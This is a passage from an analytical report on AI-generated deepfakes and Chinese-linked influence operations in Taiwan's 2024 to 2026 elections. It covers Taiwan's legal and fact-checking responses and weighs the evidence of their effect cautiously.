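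Niven has survey evidence that such beliefs are common. Doublethink Lab polled a representative sample of voters around the election and found that 57% of KMT supporters distrusted the electoral system. Clear majorities of KMT and TPP supporters agreed that the government was "no different from the CCP" and that Taiwan lacked freedom of speech. Doublethink Lab also asked people who had switched from the DPP to another party which issue had changed their minds. The most common answer was a conspiracy theory that DPP corruption had led to the public receiving dangerous Taiwanese-made vaccines. People who believed this tended to be less satisfied with Taiwan's democracy, with a correlation of −0.62, which is strong for a survey.

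The poll can't establish Niven's conclusion that China probably bears significant responsibility for these attitudes. People who already disliked the government would be more willing to believe the worst about its vaccines, and people who switched parties may have settled on a reason afterward. Taiwanese politicians and commentators also made many of the same accusations for reasons of their own. Niven bases the case against China largely on how long and how heavily it has promoted these stories, which is again evidence of output rather than effect.

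Other evidence has similar problems. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, hosted a meeting of Taiwanese researchers. Its report on the meeting, *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*, cites a poll in which more than half of Taiwan's TikTok users believed that President Tsai's pro-American position had provoked China, compared with 38% of non-users. TikTok, which has the same Chinese owner as CapCut, may have changed its users' minds, or it may have attracted people who already held this view.

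The best case for an effect on trust rests on the fraud rumours that spread around the count. Videos alleging that poll workers had stuffed ballot boxes, or that disappearing ink would invalidate votes, circulated before, during and after election day, and some drew millions of views, according to GMF. Influential YouTubers repeated the claims, one of them in a 16-minute video posted the day after the vote, Hung and colleagues report. Before that, 66% of TPP voters had told Doublethink Lab that they trusted the electoral process. Niven believed the rumours had spread so widely among them that this figure was probably already out of date. GMF thought the rumours had not damaged confidence more broadly. Neither Niven nor GMF established how many of the popular videos came from China, and ordinary disappointment at Ko's defeat could explain some of their appeal.

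To measure the campaign's effect, researchers would have to compare people who saw its material with similar people who did not, ideally by questioning the same voters several times. None of these sources did that. When Doublethink Lab launched its first report on the election, its analysts admitted that they had difficulty telling real public opinion from manipulation, Taiwan News reported. Hung and colleagues nevertheless conclude that false information does not affect political decisions in the short term but shapes debate about national identity and China in the long term. That is plausible, but they relied on news reports and other organisations' findings and measured neither effect.

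### The network's reach since the election

Newer evidence suggests that Storm-1376 still struggles to find an audience. In 2025, Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* concluded from engagement figures that influence operations using AI still had limited ability to reach real people, and that researchers had largely overestimated how much AI would improve them. Many still produced bad grammar, stiff synthetic presenters and profile pictures with an AI tool's watermark. In April 2026, Storm-1376 targeted elections to the Tibetan parliament-in-exile with "growing sophistication but limited reach", according to the *Social Media* page where the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) lists its investigations.

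Google continues to remove large numbers of channels linked to China. PPC Land's *Google terminates over 18,500 channels in Q3 2025 influence operations* reports that Google terminated about 11,500 of them in the third quarter of 2025, more than half in September. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) lists another 147 removed in a single action in January 2026. Not all of these channels necessarily belonged to Storm-1376, and the counts show how much was uploaded, not how many people watched.

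AI-generated political videos can attract viewers. In late 2023 ASPI found a separate Chinese network whose YouTube channels used AI voices to argue, among other things, that China was winning its technology war with the United States. The channels had just under 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes another group of more than two dozen channels, which together had close to two million subscribers. These channels imitated news reports and sometimes included invented events, apparently to collect views. Nobody has publicly linked them to Storm-1376.

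Storm-1376 has had similar tools since at least 2023 but a much smaller following. One likely reason is that YouTube keeps deleting its channels, so many of its videos appear on new accounts with no subscribers. A fake endorsement would reach more people within a few hours if it were posted on a channel that people already watched.

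## What did Taiwan do about it, and what has changed since?

No Taiwanese authority is known to have responded to the Gou recordings. No statement about them has turned up, in English or Chinese, from the Investigation Bureau, prosecutors or the election commission. Gou's own office had disowned the open letter two days before the vote, but no statement from it about the recordings has turned up either. Investigators may have looked into the videos without announcing it. But nobody in Taiwan had a pressing reason to comment, because YouTube had acted before many people heard the recordings, and Microsoft described them only in April, almost three months after Lai won the election.

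But officials and civic groups had been dealing with other election fakes since the previous summer, and those cases roughly show how they could have responded to the Gou recordings.

### The recording of Ko Wen-je

At 8 p.m. on 16 August 2023, while Lai was visiting Paraguay and the United States, someone emailed several newsrooms, promising Ko's inside story of the American visit. The sender attached the 58-second clip in which a voice like Ko's talked about payments to Lai's supporters, and claimed it came from an internal TPP meeting in the first week of August, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023). The speech was jumbled, with many incomplete sentences.

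The TPP immediately called the clip a fake, and Ko's campaign office reported it to the Investigation Bureau. Hung and colleagues report that a fact-checking organisation consulted experts, who found it hard to tell whether the audio was forged. The bureau ran the file through Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection platform, according to Chien's *Bureaus to be on disinformation alert*. On 25 August, the bureau announced that the recording was very probably a deepfake.

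The official finding took nine days, which did little harm because the election was five months away. In the meantime, journalists had a prompt denial from the man whose voice was faked. If a fake had been released on polling day, voters would have had only the denial to rely on.

Prosecutors never announced who made the Ko clip. When Chien wrote about the case later in the campaign, they were still tracing its source and had not ruled out an "external force".

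### Watching for fakes before the vote

Prosecutors expected political disinformation to increase sharply between seven and three days before the election. The Investigation Bureau and the police's Criminal Investigation Bureau therefore planned to monitor the internet around the clock in the last days of the campaign and send anything about the presidential race to the Taipei District Prosecutors' Office. Investigators were also following cryptocurrency and other suspicious payments to find local collaborators. The Supreme Prosecutors' Office offered rewards of up to NT$20 million (about US$640,000) for reports of election interference. It is not known whether the monitors noticed the Gou videos.

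The authorities had caught at least one similar fake quickly. In November 2023, a 27-second YouTube video appeared to show Lai praising the proposed alliance between the KMT and TPP. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reported that law enforcement spotted the video and YouTube removed it before it spread widely. The centre's reporters found the original, a live broadcast from 16 November, and saw that somebody had cut the word "not" from Lai's remarks. In the fake, the picture jumped at 11, 17 and 22 seconds, and Lai's lips did not match the words in several places.

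The Taiwan FactCheck Center had no original to compare with the fake Lai audio of December, so it checked whether the source was credible, whether the content was plausible and had appeared in the news, and whether forensic analysis supported the recording. The clip failed all three checks. The Gou recordings would have been harder to dismiss as implausible, since people who knew him were already insisting that he favoured Hou. A fact-checker could still have noticed that no newspaper had reported an endorsement and asked Gou's office about it, as one had done with the letter.

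Fact-checkers also studied the accounts that spread a video. Li reports that the 101 accounts behind the video about Lai's supposed mistresses left identical comments and had copied their profile pictures from celebrities and other users. The few with any posts had copied those too. This method exposes a coordinated campaign even when nobody can prove that the audio or video is synthetic, but it takes time and can't begin until the video has spread a little.

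### What the 2023 election law allows

In May 2023 the legislature amended Taiwan's two election acts, one for presidential elections and one for legislative and local elections, partly to deal with deepfakes. Under Article 90 of the presidential election act, anyone who spreads a falsehood to get a candidate elected or defeated, in a way that could harm the public or another person, faces up to five years in prison, or up to seven if they use a deepfake of a candidate. Courts can raise either sentence by half if the motive was profit.

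Article 47-3 sets up a procedure for taking deepfakes down. It defines a deepfake as false words or actions, produced by computer synthesis or other technology, that are convincing enough for others to believe. A candidate or would-be candidate who learns of one on television or the internet may pay a fee and ask the police to examine it. So may the target of a recall vote and the person leading the recall. If the police find that the material is a deepfake, the applicant can send the police findings to the broadcaster or platform, which has two days to remove the material or restrict access to it. A company that fails to do so faces a fine of NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about US$6,400 to US$320,000), and the authorities can fine it repeatedly.

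### Could Gou have used the procedure?

Gou could not apply to the police about the recordings. The police accept applications only from the day the election is announced until the day before voting, which was 12 January, and the recordings appeared on the 13th. Gou was also almost certainly ineligible by then, because he had withdrawn before registering as a candidate and could no longer be a would-be candidate once registration closed on 24 November. Hou was a candidate, but the act lets people apply only about fakes of themselves, and the recordings did not imitate his voice.

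Even without these obstacles, the procedure would have been too slow. The applicant would first have needed a police report, and a platform that received the request on the morning of the vote could then have waited until 15 January to comply. YouTube acted faster than the law would have required.

The seven-year penalty did not apply either, because it covers deepfakes of candidates and of people involved in recalls. Prosecutors would have had to use the ordinary five-year offence, and it is doubtful that even this applied. *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究*, the Supreme Prosecutors' Office's guide to the amended law, works through a hypothetical case in the 2024 election and ends the period in which the offence can be committed on 12 January, the day before the vote. Article 90 has no such cut-off, so a court might disagree. According to the guide, most legal opinion holds that the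 period starts when candidates register, which in this election was between 20 and 24 November. On that view, the Ko recording, from August, came too early.

Article 50 of the act is a better fit. It forbids anyone to campaign on polling day, with fines of NT$100,000 to NT$1 million for individuals. A video that urged people on 13 January to vote for Hou would probably have broken this rule whether the voice was real or fake.

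The guide also describes an informal route. Any member of the public can report a suspected fake at any time to the Criminal Investigation Bureau or the Investigation Bureau, which can then ask the platform to deal with it under the platform's own rules. This route has no statutory deadline. It was the only practical option for the Gou recordings.

Candidates seem to prefer the informal route too. According to Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, nobody had reported an election deepfake through the official procedure by October 2026. Lin argues that the safeguards legislators added to protect free speech have left the law largely ineffective. He may be right, but candidates also have little reason to pay for a police examination when a public denial is free and platforms often remove fakes on request.

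As of August 2026, legislators had not amended the presidential election act since 2023. They last revised the act for local elections in July 2026, changing only Article 26, which does not cover deepfakes. A public figure who is not a candidate and is faked on the day of the 2028 presidential election would be no more able to use the procedure than Gou was.

### Why the penalties rarely reach anyone abroad

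To charge anyone, prosecutors have to find out who made or spread a fake and show that the person knew it was false. The guide cites a court ruling that people who had reasonable grounds to believe a false story are not guilty of spreading it. Li wrote after the 2024 election that it was hard in practice to find the people responsible, let alone prove their intentions.

Operators abroad can easily make this harder. In a second case from the 2024 campaign, somebody posted a list of thousands of Taiwanese whom the intelligence services had supposedly wiretapped. Investigators concluded that the list came from a foreign source using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Even if they had identified the person, they would have needed another government to make an arrest, and China's is unlikely to help Taiwan prosecute people for working on China's behalf. The United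 States has the same problem in its case against 34 Chinese police officers.

The law works better against people in Taiwan. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) reports that by 16 November 2026 police had handled 251 cases of disinformation about that month's local elections. The judicial authorities were investigating 145 of them further, and all 193 suspects were Taiwanese. Kuo Shih-chieh, the deputy head of the police agency, said VPNs and similar methods made it hard to determine whether the material came from China. Local suspects are the ones police can find, so their number is weak evidence of how much of the disinformation was local.

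### Channels with an audience

Many AI-generated videos appeared about the KMT's October 2025 election for party chair. One showed a candidate, Hau Lung-pin, kissing a city councillor at a press conference. Hau blamed overseas accounts, and his ally Jaw Shaw-kong, Hou's running mate in 2024, accused China of interfering. Mandarin Peel points out in *AI Slopaganda in the KMT Election* that this was a notable change for the party, whose politicians had often disputed such claims.

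Dozens of the videos showed AI-generated women praising Hau's rival, Cheng Li-wun, and most of the videos did not try to deceive viewers about a real event. The channels behind them had often built an audience beforehand. One channel, Firefly, spent three months posting heartwarming stories about Taiwanese people helping foreigners, then turned to politics. Others had previously covered wildlife or travel in Japan. Some channels drew millions of views, and many had subtitles in simplified characters. After the vote, most went back to harmless subjects. As far as anyone knows, the Gou recordings had no comparable channel behind them.

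Cheng began as an outsider and won by 14.3 percentage points. Jerry Yu, an analyst at Doublethink Lab, told Mandarin Peel that the videos must have made a "big difference", because otherwise she would not have won. Her victory is poor evidence for that, since she was also a strong speaker, won over important figures in the party and appealed to members who were losing trust in the United States. Yu is more persuasive when he argues that propagandists have used AI mainly to produce more videos faster, not to make them more believable.

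### The GoLaxy documents

Leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, an AI company with links to the Chinese government, point to a different use of AI, in which fictional people talk to voters. The Institute of National Security at Vanderbilt University, in the United States, obtained the documents, which total nearly 400 pages, and published them in August 2025. According to the Taipei Times, which drew on a report in Japan's Yomiuri Shimbun, GoLaxy monitors social networks to find the people who influence opinion on a subject, then analyses their values, psychology and way of speaking, including dialect. It creates a fictional character with similar traits, which can post messages and argue with real users.

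The documents reportedly contain evidence that GoLaxy had used such methods in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Tom Wilson, a specialist in public governance, wrote in a 2026 Taipei Times commentary that GoLaxy's data included 23 million Taiwanese household registration records. That would cover roughly the whole population. GoLaxy denied building bot networks or psychological profiles, and said it had done no work related to Hong Kong or elections.

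Company papers can exaggerate what a product does, so they are better evidence of GoLaxy's ambitions than of its results. GoLaxy has no known connection to the Gou recordings. But an invented person who chats with voters for months would escape most of Taiwan's defences against deepfakes. The character imitates no real person, so no candidate could ask the police to examine it, and a fact-checker would have no original recording to find.

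### The local elections of November 2026

Taiwan voted for mayors, councillors and other local officials on 28 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026) reports that in October the National Security Bureau, the main intelligence agency, told lawmakers China had spread more than 2.5 million pieces of false or disputed information aimed at Taiwan in the first nine months of the year. That was about 48% more than before, according to the bureau. "Disputed" is a broad category, and some of the increase could reflect better detection.

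BBC Verify and The Reporter, a Taiwanese news outlet, investigated one network that had published more than 500 fake videos attacking the DPP within a year, many with the watermark "noxparable" (洪, 2026, *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣*). Its videos had collected tens of millions of views since May 2025, more than half of them in the four months before the vote. The most widely shared one put the face of Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei, on a man taking drugs. Shen denied it and took legal action. Other videos falsely claimed that Lai held an American green card and would flee in a war.

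These figures are far larger than any known for the Gou recordings, though they may overstate how many people were deceived. Some of the videos were plainly mockery, such as one of Lai in a McDonald's uniform, and people may have watched them as jokes. The evidence of a Chinese link is reasonably strong. Some accounts were connected to Borderless, a Chinese company that Taiwan's security authorities had previously accused of running influence operations. Accounts that claimed to be Taiwanese used simplified characters, and many gave locations in mainland China or Hong Kong. The investigators also noted that the accounts posted during office hours, which is weak evidence in Taiwan. 洪 does not connect the network with Storm-1376.

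According to WebIndia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), The New York Times, citing work at Vanderbilt, reported that China was also using AI-generated social media personas before the local elections. On 4 December, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported on Doublethink Lab's study of suspected Chinese accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, in *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). Posts from 100 of the accounts had more than 25 million views, and most of the accounts criticised the DPP. Nobody has yet shown how these campaigns affected the results.

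### New countermeasures and an abandoned bill

Before the 2026 elections, district prosecutors formed a task force on deepfakes, and the Ministry of Digital Affairs planned a network for people to report them (Jao, 2026, *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*). In November the election commission ran advertisements warning voters about AI fakes. Candidates still relied on the methods Ko's team had used in 2023. When a fake film poster showed Chiang Wan-an, the KMT mayor of Taipei, as a gunman eliminating his opponents, his campaign went to the police and issued a public denial.

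Jao argues that official measures concentrate on identifying fake content and neglect the accounts that distribute it. The platforms have done more about them. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had disrupted a network from China whose members used Taiwanese internet addresses and ran several Facebook pages criticising the DPP. They had spent about $15,000 on advertising, partly in Chinese yuan and Hong Kong dollars. Jao thinks people ran this network by hand, without AI. According to 洪, before the November vote the government reported to Meta nearly 2,700 accounts that it said were part of China's information campaigns, and Meta removed them all.

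Meta cooperated in these cases, but Taiwan has no general law that makes platforms assess or report on such networks. The National Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, drafted a bill to regulate platforms in 2022, but it never reached the legislature because of concerns about freedom of speech. In its account of the Ko case, the Taiwan FactCheck Center noted that critics of disinformation laws often say they let a government silence its opponents. The centre itself prefers teaching people to recognise falsehoods. The critics' objection is especially strong in Taiwan, because many of the stories that China promotes also come from opposition politicians, and a DPP government would have enforced the rules. Requiring platforms to publish data on coordinated accounts would carry less risk of censorship than ordering them to remove false statements, and Jao points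 to a proposed American law that would open platforms' data to researchers.

Much of the work therefore still falls to civic groups, which have less money than they did in 2024. Wilson wrote that they have long relied on foreign donors, which keeps them independent of the government and partly out of party disputes. But cuts in global funding in 2025 forced some groups in the region to close, including the Asia Fact Check Lab, which had traced the paternity-test rumour about Lai to its source.
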